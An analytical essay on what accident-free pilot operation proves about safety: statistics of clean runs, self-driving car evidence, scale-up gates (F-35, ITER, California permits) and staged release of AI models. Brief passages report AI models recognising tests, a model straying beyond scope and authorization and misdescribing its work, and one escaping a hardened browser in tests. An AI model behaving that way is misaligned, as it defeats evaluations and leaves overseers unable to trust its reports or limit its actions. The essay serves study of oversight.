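Suppose a plant has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough clean trials that a plant with that failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing them. That means (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

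*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials needed is 2,995 with no failures, about 4,740 with one failure, and about 6,290 with two.

For a plant that runs continuously, the tester measures the evidence in operating time. If accidents happen at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a period *T* is *e* raised to the power of minus the rate times *T*. That chance is 5 per cent when the rate is about 3/*T*, so after a period *T* without accidents, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*T*.

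A pilot that runs for two years without an accident therefore shows only that the rate is at most 1.5 accidents a year. At that rate, eight copies running for five years, or 40 plant-years, would have 60 accidents. Engineers normally have other reasons to think a plant is safer than that, but the two accident-free years alone do not rule it out. To show that the eight copies would average no more than one accident in total over five years, the pilot would have to run for 120 years without an accident.

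The reactor at T2 Laboratories, a Florida company, exploded during batch 175. Even if the previous 174 batches had all gone perfectly, they would have shown only that the chance of an explosion was below about 1.7 per cent a batch, or one in 59.

Short tests are much better at exposing bad designs than at confirming good ones. A plant that averages one accident a month has about a 5 per cent chance of going three months without one, so a few accident-free months are good evidence against a flaw that severe.

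### How far must a car drive?

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. In 2013, traffic crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They converted the miles into years by assuming that 100 test cars drove day and night at 25 miles an hour.

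| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

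The third row assumes that the developer also wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, proving that they had a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. Google, the leading developer, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

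Fortune (2016) quoted the RAND researchers as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That turned out to be too pessimistic for injuries, because the difference between driverless cars and human drivers was large enough to detect with fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, reports that Kusano and colleagues had data on only 7.1 million miles in 2024 when they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo grew out of Google's project.

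By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas would have had, and 94 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure means about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

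Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used legally required crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not motorways, and analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

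RAND's calculation still applies to deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for statistical significance. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, with about a one in eleven chance of causing none. Even if Waymo caused no deaths over that distance, the record would therefore not show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was lower than the human rate.

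These data also came too late to help decide whether the cars should go into service, since most come from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo based that decision on a safety case, which it checks afterwards against its crash record. A mileage requirement like California's for self-driving cars can screen out poor vehicles, but no practical test distance could show in advance that a good one rarely kills anyone.

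### Growing by steps

If convincing evidence comes only from extensive operation, the owner can expand in small steps, using evidence from each step to support the next. This leaves open how large a step a clean record justifies.

Suppose the owner knows nothing about the accident rate and treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start, an assumption that statisticians call a flat prior. A clean period *T* makes high rates less believable. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance of no accident during a further period *k* times as long is

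1 / (1 + *k*)

So if the owner doubles the total operating time, the chance of getting through the new period without an accident is 50 per cent. If the owner adds 10 per cent, the chance is 91 per cent. If the owner goes straight from one pilot's two clean years to 40 plant-years across eight copies, *k* is 20 and the chance is about 5 per cent.

Expanding in small steps lets the owner stop after an accident, but it does not make an accident less likely over the same total operation. Seven steps of 10 per cent nearly double the operating time, and the chance of completing all seven without an accident is 51 per cent, much the same as for one big step. If an accident happens on the third small step, the owner can halt the expansion while few copies are running, so the copies that would have followed never repeat it.

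The flat prior is very pessimistic, because nobody would start a plant they knew nothing about. But confidence based on design reviews can also be misplaced. In a talk, Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability at City, University of London, gave a hypothetical example in which 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent are badly flawed and have one in 100. A passenger on the first flight of a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong.

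Safe flights quickly reduce that doubt. A badly flawed model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 flights safely, and after that many safe flights the risk on the next one is down to about 7 in a million. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

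### Bootstrapping confidence

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this reasoning into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. The assessor supplies only the probability, estimated before operation begins, that the system has no fault capable of causing an accident, and the method assumes the worst case for everything else.

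The worst case is a fault of middling severity, because a very dangerous one would probably have caused an accident already and a very mild one probably won't cause one for a while. Suppose the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that there is no fault, and wants to operate the system for five times as long as it has run so far. The worst-case fault is then one that had about a 69 per cent chance of causing no accident up to now. The clean record lowers the chance that such a fault exists from 10 to about 7 per cent. If it does exist, it has an 84 per cent chance of causing an accident in the coming period. The overall risk of an accident is therefore about 6 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 94 per cent confident of a safe period.

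The table, from figures that Bishop and colleagues calculated, gives the initial confidence needed for different steps.

| Next period, as a multiple of clean operation so far | For 90% confidence of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who begins with even odds can reach 95 per cent confidence after a pilot if the step up in scale is a fifth. If the step is hundredfold, the assessor must already be about 95 per cent confident before the pilot to reach the same level, so the pilot adds almost nothing and a regulator who approves the step is relying on the design review.

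Bishop and colleagues call the period of future operation that an accident-free record supports the "confidence horizon". It gets shorter in calendar time as the fleet grows, because more vehicles use it up faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. If that record supports five times as much future operation, or 600 vehicle-months, the five vehicles could run for another ten years. But if ten new vehicles start each month, the fleet reaches 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. The owner can keep the horizon from dropping below 15 months by adding only three vehicles a month for the first year. A regulator could use the horizon to limit the rate of growth, which may be easier to enforce than a single decision to allow or refuse scale-up.

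The method depends on conditions that many technologies do not meet. The system and its use must stay the same, so the record from before a software update no longer counts unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe. Past trials must also resemble future ones, and a summer of driving provides little evidence about safety on ice. Some AI models can recognise a test, which undermines this condition. A single accident also invalidates the argument, because the formula covers only records without accidents. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming, but even an acceptably safe car will have one eventually.

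A complex system almost certainly contains some fault, so the assessor cannot honestly assign a high probability to its being perfect. Bishop and colleagues suggest instead using the probability that its failure rate is below some tiny figure, which works as long as the planned operation is short. They think this approach suits mining trucks or driverless metros throughout their service lives, but road cars only in the early stages.

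Nearly all these calculations also treat each trial as independent, although a thousand trips along the same quiet street provide much less evidence than a thousand different trips. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, after a long run without failures, this assumption can give the most optimistic answer consistent with what an assessor believes. If the assessor allows for related trials, further success can even reduce confidence, because a very long clean run may suggest that the trials keep repeating the same easy case. This problem disappears if the system could be entirely free of faults, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses the example of a simple reactor protection system.

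### Other ways to learn about rare accidents

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a pilot may produce enough of them to estimate the accident rate. Fortune reported that in Google's early road tests, human drivers stepped in 13 times to stop a car from causing an accident. If an engineer knows that one near miss in 100 becomes an accident, ten near misses in a two-year pilot imply about one accident every 20 years. This estimate depends on the one-in-100 figure, which usually comes from older technology and may be wrong for a system that fails in new ways. Crews may also stop reporting near misses if each one delays the project.

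*CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining near misses with tests and field data into a single stated level of confidence for each kind of driving situation. This keeps a good record on clear days from hiding a poor one in rain. But the result still depends on how well the near misses predict crashes.

Component tests work when engineers can repeat on a bench an event that is rare in a working plant. An emergency valve may open once a year in service, but a laboratory can open it 3,000 times in a few weeks. If two such valves each fail once in 1,000 attempts and either can do the job, the chance that both fail is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. Demonstrating that rate by testing the pair directly would take about three million attempts.

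If two valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. If one in 20 failures of the first valve has a cause that also disables the second, such as dirt in a shared pipe, the chance that both fail is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. The same applies to a self-driving car with a separate safety monitor. Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can judge how effective the monitor is without knowing which mistakes that particular car makes.

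Fault analysis looks for shared causes of this kind. Engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, or start from a failed part and work forwards to the effects. At Tooele, a risk assessment identified the danger of melting Weteye bombs, which the Johnston Atoll pilot had never handled. Analysis costs little compared with a pilot, but it covers only the failures that somebody thinks of.

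A stress test provokes rare events on purpose. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. It measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times the rate it gives for an average human driver. The test took 936 hours of computing and endangered nobody. However, it covered only the software that plans the car's movements, because the simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings, which a real car has to get from its sensors.

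Stress tests can also concentrate on the worst outcomes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence because Waymo cannot yet show a statistical result for deaths on the road. But people had caused these crashes, so the exercise could not reveal a kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

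Of these methods, I would trust none to replace operation alone.

Near misses, analysis and stress tests are most persuasive together, when a near miss on the road matches a weakness that the analysis predicted and a stress test can reproduce it.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

A gate needs acceptance criteria that are fixed before results come in. At Johnston Atoll, evaluators got very different destruction rates from the same campaign because they counted idle hours differently. What counts as a failure is just as open to dispute. An owner can call a minor leak an accident, a maintenance problem or an unrepresentative event, and will be tempted to choose whichever label lets the plant pass.

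The choice of when to stop testing also affects the figures. Suppose a plant fails on average once in 1,000 trials, the rate the regulator wants to exclude. It has a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. But if the owner may start again after every failure and report only the final run, the plant will eventually pass, after an average of about 19,000 trials and 19 failures. The owner would then report 2,995 trials with no failures, even though the full record would show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

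Even when every trial is counted, an owner can gain extra chances to pass by extending the test after a failure. The owner might plan to stop after 2,995 clean trials, but extend the test to 4,740 trials after one failure and to 6,290 after two. Each result would support the claim if the regulator had chosen that test length in advance. With all three chances, though, the unacceptable plant passes about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

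Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it affects comparisons too. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that researchers who compare two equally good treatments and check for a significant difference five times as the data accumulate will find one about 14 per cent of the time, although each check has only a 5 per cent error rate. With ten checks, the figure is 19 per cent.

A regulator must consider how often a procedure will let bad plants through, and an owner who controls when the test ends can make that happen more often. Some statisticians object that the reason for stopping should not matter, because under Bayes' rule, which the bootstrapping method uses, an assessor reaches the same conclusion whatever the owner intended. That is correct if the assessor sees the complete record and starts from an honest assumption.

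A test can be sound even if researchers check the results partway through, as long as they plan the checks in advance. Medical researchers often do this, using a stricter threshold at each check so that the total chance of error stays at 5 per cent. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and evaluates an outcome once a calculation suggests that it has driven far enough to detect a difference. Timing an analysis by distance is much safer than timing it by how good the results look. Waymo also updates its figures repeatedly, but a difference as large as 3 serious crashes against 50 would remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction for those updates.

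Repairs are harder to handle. If a pilot fails and the owner fixes the cause, the earlier clean trials tested a different design. Discarding them along with the failure seems fair, but an owner who can do this without limit can keep restarting until the plant passes by luck. The regulator also cannot assume that the fix helped. Bishop and colleagues point out that repairs to systems based on machine learning may simply raise and lower the failure rate. The criteria can deal with this by restarting the count after each repair, keeping every earlier failure on the public record, and limiting the number of restarts before the owner has to submit a new design.

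## Who certifies the pilot, and how gates are enforced or bypassed

Limiting how often an owner may restart a test does little good if the owner also decides whether the pilot has passed. Other authorities can make that decision, but each has its own weakness.

| Who decides | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Southern California Edison, which judged its new steam generators to be a minor change | Knows the plant best | Pays for any delay |
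| The ministry that runs the programme | The Secretary of Defense, who certified the Johnston Atoll tests to Congress | Can stop its own contractors at once | Is judging its own work |
| An independent tester | The Pentagon's test director | Has no production schedule to meet | Usually reports but cannot refuse |
| A regulator | The French nuclear safety authority, ASN | Can refuse permission or withdraw it | Relies on the operator's data |
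| A legislature | California's, on new nuclear plants | No ministry can overrule it | Has little technical expertise |

In 1976, California's legislature banned new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that somebody has demonstrated a way to dispose of high-level waste, and it gave itself the power to reject that finding. The commission has never made the finding, so in practice the law has become a moratorium. No company in California can run the test that would end it, because the federal government controls waste disposal.

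An authority also needs a way to enforce a refusal. Congress can decline to fund the next stage, and it is a crime for American officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Withholding funds can stop a programme before anything is built, but only if the programme needs public money. For a private company, a regulator can make the limit a condition of the licence, then fine the company or revoke the licence if the company breaks that condition.

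At a hold point, work stays stopped until the regulator approves it, so the operator has to produce the evidence. Under a revocable permit, the operator can continue until the regulator finds a reason to intervene.

Outsiders can object in court, but judges mostly check whether the authority followed the law and defer to it on safety. The challenges to the breeder reactor near Detroit and to the Tooele incinerator both failed.

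### The F-35 and the meaning of "low rate"

American law has an unusually explicit gate for weapons. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon may not go beyond "low-rate initial production" until it has completed operational tests, in which military crews use it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision to expand production until the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress have that report.

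The law gives the director a good deal of independence. The director approves the test plan in writing and decides how many aircraft or missiles to buy for the tests. The manufacturer's employees may not help run the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and contractors that helped develop the weapon may not set the criteria for judging it. Congress gets the same text as the Secretary. An assessment based only on computer models or documents does not count as a test.

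But the ban ends once the tests are complete and the report has arrived, even if the report is damning. The department buying the weapon then decides what to do.

Section 4231 of the U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed to supply the tests, establish a production base and permit "an orderly increase in the production rate". The last purpose could justify almost any quantity. The official who approves the weapon's development sets the quantity and approves any increase. If the quantity is more than 10 per cent of the planned total, the Secretary has to give Congress the reasons but does not need Congress to accept them.

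The F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, severely tested these rules. Its development began in 2001. The table uses figures from *Joint Strike Fighter*, a 2013 GAO audit, to compare American orders with development flight tests, which come before operational tests.

| Fiscal year | US aircraft ordered so far | Share of development flight tests done in time to inform that year's order |
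|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | None |
| 2009 | 28 | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 2% |
| 2011 | 90 | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | 22% |
| 2013 (planned) | 150 | 34% |

GAO advised the Pentagon in 2006 to delay production of the Joint Strike Fighter until flight tests showed that the aircraft performed as expected. The Pentagon "partially concurred" and went ahead. By 2009 it wanted to speed up its purchases by 169 aircraft, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2009). The Pentagon cut its near-term orders after 2010 but still planned to buy 289 aircraft before development flight testing ended.

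Approval for full-rate production of the F-35 was due in 2019 but had to wait for a simulator. The operational tests included 64 scenarios that the services could not reproduce in the air, such as attacks on modern air defences, and the simulator for them was years late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reported that Lockheed was still building more than 125 aircraft a year while the required tests were unfinished. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the aircraft was in low-rate production only "in a strictly legalistic sense" and recalled that Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, had called this overlap of testing and production "acquisition malpractice".

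The services finished the simulated tests in September 2023, and the test director issued a classified report in February 2024. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's purchasing chief, approved full-rate production on 12 March. By then Lockheed had built more than 990 aircraft, including those for allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). Approval made no visible difference to output, because the factory had already been working at or near full rate for several years, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late.

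### What the early aircraft cost

In 2013 the F-35 programme office expected to spend about $900 million correcting aircraft from the first four annual orders, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American aircraft. It projected another $827 million for the next six orders, or roughly $3.6 million per American aircraft. A separate Pentagon estimate, reported by Drew for Flightglobal, was $1.69 billion, including $500 million for problems not yet found.

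That is less than 0.5 per cent of the programme's $442 billion acquisition cost, so a defender of early production could call it a fair price for getting aircraft sooner. Waiting was also expensive, because older fighters had to be kept flying partly to cover for the late F-35. In 2012 GAO estimated that extending the lives of 450 of them would cost almost $5 billion.

The retrofit estimates, though, leave out flaws that the programme chose not to fix. In 2008 Lockheed discovered that the cooling system would need more air from the engine than expected. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided it was too late because the engine's design and verification were complete. They accepted extra wear instead, and the programme has since added $38 billion to its estimate of lifetime costs because of the cooling problem. A stricter limit on production might not have prevented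 this, because the obstacle was the completed design rather than the number of aircraft already built.

The tests also covered aircraft with older computers than those being built by March 2024. Rosenberg (2024) reported for Janes that deliveries were suspended on the day of the approval because the software for the new computers did not work reliably. In July the Pentagon began accepting aircraft that could not fight. In September 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had accepted 174 of them by May, mostly for training, and was withholding about $5 million on each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the head of the programme, Michael Schmidt, blamed the attempt to develop, test and operate the aircraft at the same time.

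The share of time that F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, according to GAO (2026). Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to new jets without working software, and also cited scarce parts and corrosion.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test director's office from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Congress did not have to vote, because the law guarantees the director's powers but not the size of the staff. DOT&E's *Legislation*, the office's list of the statutes it works under, still included Section 4171 in August 2026. The director therefore has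 the same duties with about half the staff and without the contractors who did much of the analysis.

### California's three permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, another for testing them without one, and a third for deploying them in public service. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers.

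By June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the permits it needed to charge for driverless rides at night in parts of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco officials objected, and the city's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of self-driving cars getting in the way of its crews. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour but conceded that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

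A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV says that the video ended before the dragging, that it learned about the dragging from another agency, and that it obtained the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that its staff had tried to play the recording over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging. The lawyers blamed bad judgement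 and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof of a plan to deceive.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

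The permits did not keep a car with a serious flaw off the road, but they let the DMV remove it 22 days after the crash. The DMV could have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging from the start.

The DMV has since added minimum test distances, in rules it proposed in April 2025, revised that December and announced in final form in April 2026. A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it can apply for deployment. For heavy vehicles, which California had previously excluded, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating weather. Previously, its main formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit.

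These distances are far below the 3.9 million injury-free miles in RAND's calculation. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury rules out only injury rates more than about 78 times the human rate. The rule also would not have stopped Cruise, which had passed a million driverless miles by February 2023. It will mainly stop newcomers from skipping a stage. The power to limit fleets looks more useful, because the DMV can use it when it has doubts but not enough evidence to revoke a permit.

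### The French regulator and ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, paid for by the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. A regulator used its hold points to stop a step that would have been very hard to reverse, even though the project had powerful backers. These hold points are not scale-up gates, because no plans to build copies depend on ITER's results.

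The reactor's hot gas will sit inside a ring-shaped steel vessel, which the builders must weld from nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each. When ASN set the conditions for construction, it made reactor assembly a hold point. On 25 January 2022, ASN told ITER that it could not release the hold point. The edges of the first sectors did not match the design, which cast doubt on the welds that would join them. ASN also wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect workers from radiation, and it questioned whether the concrete slab under the reactor could carry any extra shielding.

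ITER lowered the first sector into the assembly pit that May but could not weld it to the next one. In November it announced that cooling pipes on the thermal shields surrounding the vessel had also cracked. Traces of chlorine that manufacturers had left near the welds had corroded the metal. ITER lifted the sector out in July 2023 to repair both faults and began putting repaired sectors into the pit in April 2025.

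The hold point allowed time to fix the cracked pipes, although it was not meant to catch that flaw and ASN had not based its refusal on it. Replacing the pipes after the sectors had been welded into a ring would have been far harder.

In July 2024 ITER moved the start of its research from 2025 to 2034 and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion. The refusal caused only part of the delay, since the pandemic, late components and the repairs would have put the project behind schedule anyway.

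### Five ways around a gate

The F-35 shows how early production can grow until a gate has little or nothing left to delay. The obvious remedy is a fixed limit on early production that the programme cannot raise by itself. Congress in effect set that limit at zero for the mainland incinerators, and the Army obeyed it for almost five years. A limit of zero would be impractical for an aircraft factory, which needs some work to keep its staff. But the 10 per cent threshold failed because the programme could exceed it just by giving an explanation.

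Congress set a firmer limit in December 2022. A weapons programme may have only one low-rate production batch if a single fixed-price contract covers both development and early production. For comparison, the F-35 had more than a dozen low-rate batches. But a military service's purchasing chief can waive the limit, and must tell Congress within 30 days of doing so.

Another remedy is to make the manufacturer share the cost of corrections, as Lockheed and the government agreed to do from the fifth F-35 order, splitting the cost of known retrofits equally. The projected retrofit cost per aircraft fell sharply after the fourth order, but most of that drop probably came from a more mature design.

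Officials can also change what counts as success. When Lockheed was clearly going to miss most of its bonus for delivering aircraft on time, the programme office rewrote the contract so that the company could earn some of the money in other ways. The office redirected more than $100 million to software laboratories and a similar sum to repairs and test equipment. These may have been sensible purchases, but the bonus no longer pressed the company to deliver on time.

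Setting the criteria in advance seems to help. Kaplan and Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard care may explain some of the drop, since it leaves a new treatment less to improve. But it is unlikely that treatments became so much worse just as researchers lost the freedom to choose their outcomes afterwards.

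Waivers cause trouble when they become routine. For every batch of F-35s, Lockheed has asked to deliver aircraft that do not fully meet the contract. By March 2025 it had made 830 different requests, and 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Programme officials told GAO that most carried little risk, but could not produce data to support this because the details were scattered across hundreds of documents.

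NASA's experience shows that keeping a list of waivers is not enough. It formally restricted space shuttle launches because of damage to the seals in the booster rockets, then waived that restriction for six flights in a row before a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, investigators found more than 3,000 waivers in force for critical parts, more than a third of which had not been reviewed in ten years. If waivers expired, the operator would have to make its case again or stop. I know of no good test of whether that works, and a busy authority could easily renew waivers as casually as it first granted them.

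A tester may depend on the organisation it tests for money, staff or future work. The clearest evidence of how this affects results comes from Gujarat in India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles broke the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution.

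The Pentagon's test office has some of these protections, such as rules against using the manufacturer's staff, but the money for each test comes from the tested weapon's budget. The 2025 cuts also showed that rules about contractors cannot protect the office from the Secretary of Defense, who both runs the weapons programmes and controls the office's size. A minimum staff or a separate budget set by Congress would make such cuts harder. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face a similar problem if the companies can end their access.

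Withheld information is the hardest of these problems for regulators to detect, because they may not know what to ask for. Cruise already had to report crashes to the federal road safety agency, but its first reports left out the dragging. The DMV found out because a second agency had seen more of the video. Requiring companies to send raw recordings automatically to more than one authority would make such an omission harder, though officials would still need the time and skill to examine the recordings.

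Penalties matter too, but Cruise's fines were tiny for a company spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and a regulator can make that threat only if it can revoke its approval.

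## Staged release of AI models

California required Cruise to get a permit each time it wanted to use its cars more widely. AI developers also widen access to new models in steps, but they mostly decide for themselves what the steps are and when to take them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it published only the weights of a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

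Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research institutions and watched online forums for signs of planned misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by each version. The averages were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. But nobody had found strong evidence of actual misuse, so OpenAI published the full model. Afterwards, the company favoured combining staged release with early access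 for outside researchers.

The staged release was a loose check because OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would stop the next step. The pilots were also smaller than the full model, although the credibility scores suggest that the third version was a fair guide to the fourth. OpenAI could not take back any version once people had downloaded it. By late August, two researchers at Brown University had published a replica of about the full size, so withholding the original gave less protection than it had in February.

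### Releases in 2026

The leading American companies now run their strongest models on servers they control, which lets them decide who uses a model and for what. A company typically releases a model first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, and then to the public with some functions blocked.

From April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not plan to release that model to the public, and it intended to try new safeguards on a less capable one first. In June it opened Claude Fable 5 to all users but kept a companion model, Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

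Later that month, OpenAI previewed its GPT‑5.6 models with a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview would test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. The company objected to making the government access arrangement permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It released the models to the public in July.

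GPT-6 Astra went through more steps. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first it had placed there. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
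- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for such a model even before release, so the company blocked wider internal use until Astra had completed a period of restricted use and passed tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer and users intend and stays within the limits they set. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for those tasks, but OpenAI planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, a programme for network defenders.

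OpenAI then shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it described its own work to users.

| Model | Pilot | Evidence | Pass mark | Who decided | What stayed off limits |
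|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smaller versions | Partners' studies, a watch on forums, detection tests | None set beforehand | OpenAI | The larger versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use by chosen organisations | The flaws they found, and trials of safeguards on another model | None published | Anthropic | Public access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview with partners | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, partners' feedback | None published | OpenAI, with the government asking for the preview | Public access |
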